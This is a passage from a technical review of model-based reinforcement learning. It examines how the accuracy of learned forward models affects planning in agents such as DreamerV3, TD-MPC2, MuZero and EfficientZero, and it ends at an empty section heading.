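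Some planning failures come from the search. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) took tasks with a known solution and scored that solution with the planner's own model and distance. If it scores better than every candidate the planner tried, the planner would have chosen it but never found it. This was the case in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures on Push-T and 19 of 25 on Wall. On Metaworld, the known solution never scored best. The distance separated successes from failures well there when computed from real final images (0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not when computed from predictions (0.54). Better prediction should therefore help on these robot-arm tasks.

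Zhang and Li's Metaworld result looks different because none of their planner's candidates succeeded, so the distance had to rank failures against each other. Latent distance may be better at detecting whether the agent has reached the goal than at measuring its progress, which would also reconcile the Cube results of Lu and colleagues and Min and colleagues. Jia and colleagues' results on Push-T fit this explanation. When they doubled the distance to the goal, half of DINO-WM's failures became cases in which the planner scored a failing candidate at least as well as the known solution.

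## Whole-agent experiments with imagined rollouts

The planners described so far receive a goal image and compare plans by latent distance. If the environment provides rewards, an agent can also learn values and a policy. The values and policy can be enough to solve much of the task, so the agent may do well even when its forward model predicts badly.

### How Dreamer learns from predicted experience

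Dreamer is a series of agents that train their policies on rollouts of their own forward models. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks and used the same settings on all of them (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. DreamerV3 has an encoder, a forward model, a policy network called the actor, and a value network called the critic. Training repeats these steps:

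1. Act in the real environment with the current actor and store the images, actions and rewards.
2. Train the encoder and forward model on stored sequences to reconstruct the images and to predict rewards and the next latent state.
3. Encode stored sequences and use the resulting latent states as starting points.
4. From each starting point, roll the forward model forward about 15 steps, with the actor choosing every action.
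5. Predict the reward of each imagined step, and use the critic to estimate the value of each imagined state.
6. Combine these predictions into an estimated return for every step.
7. Train the critic to predict these returns, and make the actor more likely to repeat actions whose return was higher than the critic's estimate.

The return in step 6 mixes predicted rewards with the critic's values. In the form given by *R2-Dreamer* (2026), a later variant without a decoder, it is

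$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is 0 if the model predicts that the episode ends and 1 otherwise, and $v$ is the critic's value. At the last imagined state, the return is the critic's value. The estimate uses one predicted reward and the value of the next state when $\lambda = 0$, and every predicted reward and the value of the last state when $\lambda = 1$. Settings in between average the estimates from all rollout lengths. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 15 steps, about half the weight falls on the estimate that uses the whole rollout.

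The critic still supplies most of the estimated return. DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997, so if every step earned the same reward, the 15 imagined steps would account for only about 4% of the total value. The forward model matters mainly because it determines which states the critic evaluates. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on stored sequences of real experience, with a smaller weight, so that its estimates don't depend only on imagined rollouts.

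DreamerV3's training does not try to reduce the latent prediction loss further once it is below 1 nat, which helps to prevent collapse. The loss is a KL divergence rather than a squared distance because part of the latent state is random. In an ablation on 14 tasks, performance depended far more on learning to reconstruct images than on letting reward and value errors shape the latent state. That result concerns the encoder and gives little information about how accurate the rollouts need to be.

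### Three steps and a learned value

DreamerV3 acts directly from its policy, whereas TD-MPC2 plans before every move. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, combine an encoder and a forward model with networks that predict reward, value and a good action. They train the encoder, forward model, reward and value networks together on the sum of squared latent error, reward error and value error. The planner scores a candidate by

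$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \hat r(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

The sum contains the rewards predicted along the rollout, and $Q$ is the learned value of everything after it. $H$ is usually 3. In each of six rounds, the planner scores 512 candidates, some proposed by the policy network, and moves its sampling distribution toward the better ones. The agent then executes one action and plans again.

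The learned value makes such a short rollout workable because it estimates the reward that comes after the last imagined step. To swing a hanging pole upright, for example, an agent may first have to push it the wrong way. Three steps are too few to show that this push helps, but a good value estimate reflects its later benefit.

TD-MPC2 did better than DreamerV3 and the model-free agent SAC across 104 continuous control tasks, using the same hyperparameters for every task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. Its average normalized score over 80 tasks rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million, although Vakalis found that the largest version failed on the cheetah task.

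### Why short rollouts limit the damage

The case for short rollouts predates both agents. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies on data generated by a forward model that predicted physical states. Many earlier methods started rollouts where episodes start, so the model had to predict whole episodes. Janner and colleagues instead started many short rollouts from states the agent had visited in the environment, a method called branching.

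They bound how far the policy's true return can fall below the return estimated from branched rollouts of $k$ steps. Their bound simplifies to

$$\frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ is how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the part due to outdated data and increase the part due to model error. An extra step after the $k$-th is worthwhile as long as $\epsilon_m < \gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$. With a discount of 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if the model error is 90% of the policy change and 69 steps if it is half. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the best length is zero.

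Under a version of the bound that uses only the error on the old policy's data, the best number of model steps is always zero, because the bound must allow for the worst case in how fast the error grows as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues therefore measured the growth. The error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data, which justifies using the model at all.

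On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the agent performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. SAC with equally many training updates but no model data learned only slightly faster than usual, so the gain came mainly from the predicted data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends the method by adapting rollouts to where the model is reliable.

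### A perfect simulator in place of the learned model

If model error limits these agents, removing it should help a great deal. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) by replacing the learned forward model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. An earlier version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), predates the newest agents.

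Value expansion uses a model to improve the estimates from which an agent learns. From a real state, the agent rolls the model forward $H$ steps, adds up the rewards and adds the learned value of the final state:

$$Q^H(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

The version used with SAC also includes a bonus for varied actions. Critic expansion uses the estimate to train the value network. Actor expansion uses it to train the policy, computing gradients back through the whole rollout. Palenicek and colleagues compared rollouts of 0 to 30 steps on five simulated control tasks, with nine seeds each. At zero steps, the method is ordinary SAC.

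With critic expansion, the perfect simulator raised final performance by up to about 20% over both SAC and the learned model. Rollouts longer than five steps did not improve it further. With actor expansion, the simulator did not improve final performance, and long rollouts made it worse. On half-cheetah, the gradients exploded from 3 steps with the simulator but only from 20 with the learned network, so a correct model can be harder to train through than an approximate one. On four simplified Atari games, a value-learning agent gained nothing from critic expansion, even with the simulator.

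RETRACE, a model-free method that reuses recorded sequences and reweights them for the current policy, performed about as well as critic expansion with the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

Palenicek and colleagues also looked for the cause. Compounding error cannot explain the result, because the simulator has none. Longer rollouts make the estimates noisier, but the pattern stayed the same when they used a deterministic policy and when they averaged many rollouts per estimate. Changing the discount made no difference on the one task where they tried it. Their most informative finding was that the average estimate hardly changed with rollout length. The critic already predicted the expected return well, so even perfect rollouts could improve its estimates only slightly.

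This is strong evidence that better prediction can improve value expansion only a little when the learned model is already decent, but not that a bad model is harmless. Palenicek and colleagues also excluded agents that treat predicted transitions as extra training data, since a perfect model would give such agents unlimited real experience. They list the original Dreamer among value expansion methods, but DreamerV3 also trains its actor on every imagined state, and it doesn't compute the actor's gradients through the rollout. It is therefore still unclear how much DreamerV3 would gain from a perfect model.

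### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how accurate the forward models of successful agents are. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, both from the true physical state and from images, with four seeds per setting. They computed latent rollout consistency, the $R^2$ of long rollouts, on 1,000 test episodes per task.

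DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards with inaccurate rollouts, particularly when they learned from images. The table shows examples from CartPole, where the agent must swing a pole upright and keep it there. The highest possible reward is about 1,000.

| Agent and input | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, physical state | 0.82 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, physical state | 0.83 | 878 |
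| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocity | 0.05 | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, physical state | 1.00 | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, one image plus true velocity | 0.94 | 195 |

TD-MPC2's reward barely changed when its long rollouts became almost useless. Given the same kind of input, LeWorldModel had far more accurate rollouts than TD-MPC2 but earned less than a quarter of the reward. LeWorldModel has no learned value or policy, so its planner has to predict the whole swing, which takes longer than 30 steps.

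The pattern also appeared in the released 317-million-parameter TD-MPC2 model, which learned 30 tasks from physical states. The rank correlation across tasks between reward and consistency after 30 steps was −0.11. Most tasks with a simulated walker had nearly maximal reward and a consistency close to zero. With 30 tasks, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.45 and 0.26, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely. But the tasks differ in both difficulty and predictability, which could hide a benefit of accuracy within each task. For example, consistency fell as the number of state variables grew (rank correlation −0.53). TD-MPC2 also plans only three steps ahead, so errors after 30 steps need not affect its choices.

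Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had collected the test episodes for the three small tasks with random actions, so the models might have failed only in situations that their own agents avoid. They repeated the test on episodes generated by each agent. Consistency was the same or lower in every case except image-based LeWorldModel on Reacher, and agents still earned high reward despite inaccurate rollouts.

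Learning from images made prediction harder for two reasons. First, probes recovered velocities less accurately than positions from the latent states, and supplying the true velocity improved the rollouts of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel but not those of DreamerV3. Second, images are a complicated function of the physical state. To isolate this effect, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the CartPole state through up to three fixed, invertible layers that scrambled its coordinates. LeWorldModel's consistency and reward both fell as they added layers, and it solved the task only with zero or one layer.

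### Planning after removing the learned value

To find out what TD-MPC2's forward model contributes, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider discarded its reward, value and policy networks and froze the rest. They trained a probe $g$ to read the physical state from a latent state, and planned with the cross-entropy method using the cost

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_d w_d\left(g(\hat z_{t+h})_d - s^*_d\right)^2$$

where $s^*$ is the goal state, $d$ runs over its coordinates and $w_d$ is the weight of each. They tried planning horizons of up to 75 steps on the two swing-up tasks.

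Models trained on physical states had accurate rollouts and matched the full agent's reward of about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, but only when planning 20 to 50 steps ahead, compared with 3 for the original planner. Models trained on images reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, both kinds of model solved the task, and planning one step ahead was enough for a reward of about 950.

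Learned values can therefore hide a poor forward model. They summarize the distant future, so the model's predictions need to be right for only a few steps. Without learned values, the planner must predict the rest of the task, and its success depends on accuracy over long rollouts. This matters when reusing a forward model for a new task, because the old value function will not apply.

The experiment covers only one agent and three simple tasks with three seeds, and some of the drop for image-based models could come from the probe rather than the forward model.

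### New policies in frozen models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, found a similar gap in agents that learn from imagined rollouts. They reproduced five agents, including DreamerV3, and froze each agent's world model at the end of training. They then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using that agent's own learning method, and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

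| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from one training run, but the drops are large, and for each of the four agents tested, the new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the 26 games in a standard Atari set. When an independently trained policy played inside the frozen Pong models, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction without cause.

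The original policies probably did well because each agent kept collecting real games and correcting its model in the situations its current policy reached. A new policy reaches other situations, where the model's errors have not been corrected. Lu, Xia and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, and TWISTER showed a weaker effect. Simulus did not get worse and STORM's results followed no clear trend, so continual correction is only part of the explanation.

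Better prediction of the ball helped most of the policies. The ball covers few pixels, so errors in predicting it add little to the average error over the image. With an extra loss on the ball's pixels, new policies trained on generated images gained 5.8 to 12.0 points in four of the five architectures. STORM's policy stayed at −21, probably because the model's main fault was responding poorly to actions. The team chose the weight of the extra loss with the same test, which may exaggerate the gains, and every policy remained far from a perfect score.

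*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports a related result for a battle game with ten heroes, where a policy learned in long imagined rollouts. The model made errors in the states the policy visited, and collecting more real data there corrected them. The policy also took on the model's strengths and weaknesses.

### Dreamer 4 and learning without interaction

An agent that learns only from recordings can't correct its model by acting. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4 for this setting. Its forward model has 1.6 billion parameters and learned from 2,541 hours of human Minecraft play. It predicts compressed latent frames by removing noise in a few steps. The policy first imitates the players and then improves through imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations.

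Several design choices keep the policy where the model is reliable. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the imitation policy. The forward model trains on ordinary play, because training only on successful sequences would make its predictions too optimistic. It predicts clean latent frames directly, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap found prevents small errors from accumulating in long rollouts.

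In 1,000 one-hour episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an imitation policy built on the vision-language model Gemma 3. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes and was the first agent to do so without interacting with the game during training. Practice in imagined rollouts also improved Dreamer 4 over its own imitation policy, most of all for the hardest items.

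The forward model was also unusually accurate. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best competing model tested. But nobody trained the same policy in a less accurate version of the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the agent's success came from the model's accuracy.

*GroundedDream* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for real robots, using a model that generates video. Such models can produce rollouts that look right but get contact, grasping and placement wrong, and these mistakes hardly change the pixel loss. GroundedDream compares the model's rollouts with reference rollouts that have the same start, instruction and actions, and trains the model to reduce the difference over several consecutive segments at once. This lowered the error in object positions. On four real-robot tasks, policies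 trained in the corrected model succeeded more often than those trained in the uncorrected one.

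## Whole-agent experiments with tree search

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 can earn high rewards with inaccurate rollouts because a learned value estimates most of the future reward. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches a tree of predicted latent states before every move, but unlike those two agents, it is trained without comparing predicted latent states with encodings. Researchers have since analyzed trained MuZero agents to find out how accurate the forward model is and how much the agent needs it.

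### MuZero's three networks and its search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with three networks. The representation network is the encoder, and the dynamics network is the forward model, which also predicts the reward for each step. The prediction network takes any latent state, encoded or predicted, and outputs its value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are the policy prior, an initial estimate of which moves are good.

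Before each move, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The root of the tree is the encoding of the current situation. One pass through the tree is a simulation, and it has four phases (Schrittwieser and colleagues count the third as part of the second):

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search follows the action with the highest score at each node until it reaches an action it has not tried there.
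2. Expansion: the forward model predicts the reward and latent state after that action, and the search adds the latent state to the tree as a new node.
3. Evaluation: the prediction network estimates the new node's value and its policy prior.
4. Backup: the search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the estimated value, and updates the average value of every action on the path.

The agent runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation calls the forward model at most once, so choosing an Atari move takes about 50 one-step predictions, while one LeWorldModel plan takes up to 45,000.

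The score in the selection phase balances what the search has found so far against what it has yet to try:

$$Q(z,a) + P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(z,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{n+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

$Q$ is the action's average value in the tree so far, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. $P$ is the prior, $N$ is the number of times the search has taken this action from this node, and $n$ is the sum of $N$ over all actions from this node. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, so the logarithm is close to zero in searches of this size.

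After the simulations, the agent picks a move at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts at the root. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues shift these probabilities toward the most-visited actions as training goes on. If one action has 7 of 10 visits and another has the other 3, the first has a 70% chance of being picked at the start of training and about a 97% chance at the end.

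### One selection by hand

Suppose the root has 10 visits and two actions.

| Action | Average value | Prior | Visits | Bonus from the prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.346 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.296 | 0.896 |

For A, the bonus is $0.7 \times \sqrt{10}/8 \times 1.25$. The search chooses B, which has the higher value and fewer visits. If the model overrates A by 0.1, A's score becomes 0.946 and the search chooses A instead, as it would for any overestimate above about 0.05. If the model overrates both actions by 0.1, the choice stays the same, just as a shared error in goal distance leaves a ranking unchanged. Rescaling the values also removes the effect of adding a constant to every value in the tree or multiplying them all by a positive factor.

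A wrong selection wastes only one simulation. If the search visits B and B's average stays at 0.6, B's score drops to 0.849 while A's rises to 0.863, so the next simulation goes to A. Averaging also reduces the effect of a single mistake. If B's fourth visit returns a value of 0.2, B's average falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. A planner that executes the candidate with the best predicted outcome lacks this protection against the optimizer's curse. Tree search goes wrong mainly when the model is repeatedly wrong about the same action.

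### A loss that ignores the next latent state

To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stored game, encode the situation at time $t$, and roll the forward model out for $K = 5$ steps with the actions the agent really took. They then minimize

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(y_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

plus a penalty on large weights. (The reward term starts at $k = 1$.) The predicted reward $r^k$ should match the real reward $u_{t+k}$, and the predicted policy $p^k$ should match $\pi_{t+k}$, the shares of visits from the search at that point in the game. The target $y_{t+k}$ for the predicted value is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the next several real rewards plus the value that a later search estimated.

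MuZero's loss has no term that compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of the actual observation, so the L2 error between them can be large even when the predicted rewards, values and policies are right. MuZero is thus a practical attempt at value equivalence, the property Grimm and colleagues defined.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, found that predicted and encoded latent states do come apart in practice. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a latent state of only four numbers. They then took a successful episode and drew two paths through the latent space, one from encoding every real state and one from encoding the first state and rolling the forward model out from there. The paths did not overlap, and the predicted one seemed to occupy a completely different region.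 The same thing happened repeatedly in other runs.

MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind agent that plans with the true rules, in chess and shogi, and slightly outperformed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Good planning therefore doesn't require a low L2 error in latent space. But MuZero learned from 20 billion frames of Atari play, and all of its games supplied rewards.

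### What decoded latent states show

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's latent states by training it together with a decoder that reconstructs the board or screen. They tested it on 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Adding the decoder did not consistently raise or lower playing strength.

In the board games, decoded predictions stayed accurate for a few steps and became blurry by about step 20. In Atari, errors appeared sooner, especially in small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts. When Guei and colleagues rolled the model out from the start of a game, the decoded path stayed close to the real one in board games but diverged from it in Atari. Five-step rollouts, the length used in training, stayed close to the real path in all five games.

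MuZero's search also reaches positions that cannot occur, because it excludes illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended. In Gomoku, the decoded boards for such positions were blurry, but the predicted value stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, so these positions did little harm.

Guei and colleagues then investigated why value errors do not ruin the search. They compared the values computed from predicted latent states with those computed from encodings of the real positions, first one state at a time and then averaged over 15 or 30 consecutive states, as a deep search would average them. In Go, averaging cut the error substantially, because the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so the errors partly cancelled. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around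 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were all in the same direction, but they stayed within a fixed range.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that the search converges on the best action if the average error of each action's value goes to zero as visits accumulate. This condition is an assumption based on the paper's measurements, and a lasting bias toward one action violates it, as with the overrated action A in the worked example. The paper's measure compares two outputs of the same network, so a value that is equally wrong for the encoding and the prediction counts as correct.

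### How well the model evaluates other policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout. For a given state and action sequence, they compared the discounted reward the model predicted with the reward the environment actually gave.

The first test used the policy that gathered the model's training data, which is the easiest case. The model's predictions were nearly exact over short horizons, but the error grew steadily as the horizon approached the 5 or 10 steps used in training. MuZero is therefore not fully value equivalent even for its own behavior.

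Other policies were harder to evaluate. He and colleagues enumerated every action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and of four steps in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the agent's later, better policies. This limits planning, because search cannot find a better policy if the model undervalues it.

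To see how far the model alone can improve a policy, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated each new node's value with random play inside the model. They ran this search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability, and repeated both with the true environment in place of the learned model.

With a uniform prior, the learned model gave some useful guidance in Cart Pole, though much less than the true environment did. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, search in the learned model failed completely. With the policy prior, search in the learned model never beat the prior alone in Breakout. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander it improved on the prior, but by much less than search in the true environment.

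The selection formula explains why the prior helps. Suppose a node has 50 visits and the search has never tried action C, so C's value counts as 0. With a prior of 0.01, C's score is $0.01 \times \sqrt{50} \times 1.25 \approx 0.09$. The search skips C as long as another action scores higher, so the model's errors about C have no effect. With a uniform prior of 0.25 over four actions, C's score would be 2.2, and the search would have tried it long before the 50th visit. The policy prior imitates the agent's own play, where the model is most accurate. He et al. checked this in Cart Pole and found that the paths the search explored had smaller value errors with the policy prior than with the uniform one.

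This protection also limits the search, which rarely finds anything very different from what the policy already does. He et al. speculate that the forward model's main benefit may be a richer representation of values and policies than an ordinary network provides. They tested three fairly simple games, and their search did not use the value network that the full agent has. With the value network, MuZero scored far higher when it searched than when it followed the prior directly.

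In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a MuZero agent on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's world model predicted the game state rather than a latent state. They then trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions. From the current state and action alone, the network got all five right 40% of the time. When it also received the most visited path in the search tree, it got them right 87% of the time. The agent therefore mostly does what its search has simulated, so it later receives real data about the futures that influenced its choice.

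### Search in training, in play and in testing

MuZero uses search to compute targets for the policy, to choose moves while gathering data, and to choose moves during testing. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed these uses in different combinations. They ran the experiments on eight tasks: three that involve controlling simulated bodies, two Atari games, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban and 9x9 Go.

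The weakest version looked only one step ahead to compute its targets and never used search to act. Its median score was 46.7 on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. The versions in the table below add search back during training to compute targets, to act, or both, but they still act from the policy prior at test time.

| Task | Search for targets | Search for gathering data | Both |
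|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9x9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

An agent that searched throughout training but not at test time kept about 90% of full performance. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up and balance a double pendulum. In the other six tasks, the trained policy had already learned most of what search could provide, so the forward model matters mainly through the data and targets it produces during training.

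Deep search was often unnecessary too. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps during training, or left it unlimited, and measured how well the resulting policy performed. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. More depth still helped in the hardest cases. The rank correlation between depth and reward was 0.96 in Go and 0.59 in Sokoban, but −0.88 in Minipacman, where deep trees made the policy worse. One reason may be that Minipacman's ghosts move partly at random, while MuZero's forward model makes a single prediction for each action.

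### Longer searches and perfect models

Model error doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to better play, because trained agents improved little when they searched with the real environment. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model in their trained agents with the simulator and allowed up to 625 simulations per move. The median gain was about 2 percentage points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but with the simulator the agent can also plan around when the ghosts will stop being edible, which it cannot see on the screen. Palenicek and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the learned model with a simulator in value expansion.

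He et al. found a much bigger advantage for the true environment, but they had removed the value network. That probably explains the difference, since TD-MPC2 also relied far more on accurate rollouts once Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its learned value.

An agent can play terribly even with a perfect forward model. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, ignores the policy prior and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the planner used the simulator, so the errors must come from the value network. That network is unreliable in situations the agent's policy rarely reaches. A planner that ignores the prior encounters these situations constantly, and picking the maximum favors actions whose values are overestimated (the optimizer's curse).

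Searching longer gives the model more chances to be wrong, and its effect depends on the game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained MuZero think for 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training, and it played about as well as an AlphaZero agent that searched with the true rules. Across the Atari games, the average score stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Guei and colleagues found that more simulations helped in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but that thousands of simulations lowered the scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. In Hamrick and colleagues' seven tasks other than Go, using 625 simulations with the learned model lowered the median result by 4.7 points compared with the original settings.

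These results are consistent with the decoded latent states being more accurate in the board games than in Atari. A model that is accurate enough for 50 simulations may not be accurate enough for 5,000. Model accuracy therefore limits how much search an agent can use, even if the agent plays well with little search.

Testing agents in new environments exposes both kinds of error. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, then hurt them badly. Search with the simulator helped more and did not start to hurt scores until 3,125 simulations. Even with the simulator, the agents scored far below agents trained on the new type of maze.

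### A latent consistency loss when data are scarce

MuZero's original results came from billions of frames. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows the agent only 100,000 steps of play per game, about two hours. MuZero's median score there was 22.7% of human level. Ye and colleagues argue that rewards and values provide too little information to train a forward model on so little data, since each is a single number and rewards are often zero. A latent state has hundreds of numbers, so their agent, EfficientZero, adds the latent-prediction term that MuZero leaves out.

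The consistency loss pulls the predicted latent state toward the encoding of the real next observation, for five steps ahead. A small network first maps both vectors into another space, and a second small network transforms the predicted one further. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the results. For vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1,

$$\|a - b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

so minimizing this loss amounts to minimizing a squared distance between normalized vectors. Shrinking the latent space can't lower it. Training also treats the encoding of the real observation as a fixed target, which helps to prevent collapse.

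EfficientZero makes two other changes. It predicts the sum of rewards so far along the rollout, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix, instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, for instance, it is easier to predict that a motionless paddle will miss the ball than to predict the frame in which the opponent will score. EfficientZero also corrects value targets from games played by an outdated policy, by using fewer of the old rewards and running a new search. Ye and colleagues tested the changes by removing one at a time.

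| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the correction of old targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

Removing the consistency loss reduced performance the most. The score fell in 21 of the 26 games, from 20.1 to −1.5 in Pong and from 17,751 to 2,700 in Road Runner. It rose in four games and stayed the same in Freeway. Individual scores vary a lot between experiments. In a second comparison on eight games with slightly shorter training, the full agent scored 6,219 in Asterix, compared with 25,558 in the first. The consistency loss still improved the score in all eight games, so the overall effect is well supported.

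The loss also worked as intended. Ye and colleagues froze trained agents and fitted a decoder to each. With or without the loss, the decoder could reconstruct the current screen from its encoding, but it could reconstruct the basic picture from predicted latent states only for the agent trained with the loss.

EfficientZero's gain is the best evidence from whole agents that training a forward model to predict latent states accurately can improve play. But the same loss also trains the encoder. SPR, an agent that uses a very similar loss but never plans, held the previous record on this benchmark, with a median score of 41.5%. Some of EfficientZero's gain may therefore come from a better encoder rather than better predictions in the search.

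The effects were much weaker in experiments with more data. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with and without the consistency loss, at four strengths of the decoder loss.

| Game | Average without consistency loss | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (score) | 350 | 371 |
| 9x9 Go (Elo rating) | 1,021 | 1,004 |

The differences are small, and in Go the individual ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear pattern. Yet in Breakout the loss made the decoded screens much clearer. Hamrick and colleagues ran a related test with a loss that trains the latent state to predict observations (a squared error in the tasks with physical states). The model became slightly more accurate and performance began to improve sooner in most tasks, but final performance hardly changed. The exception was Acrobot, where the version that used search only for policy targets began to earn reward only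 when the loss was added.

The amount of data probably explains most of the disagreement. When an agent has few games to learn from, its network learns far more per frame from a latent target than from a reward. With enough games, the network can get the same information from rewards, values and search results, and the agent reaches about the same level without the latent target. Ye and colleagues also report that the consistency loss significantly speeds up training when data are plentiful. De Vries and colleagues had earlier added a plain squared distance to MuZero's loss. The effects were mixed according to Ye and colleagues, but the test covered only two small tasks whose observations were short lists of numbers. Latent accuracy seems to matter most when data are scarce and high-dimensional.

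### Tree search on robot tasks in 2026

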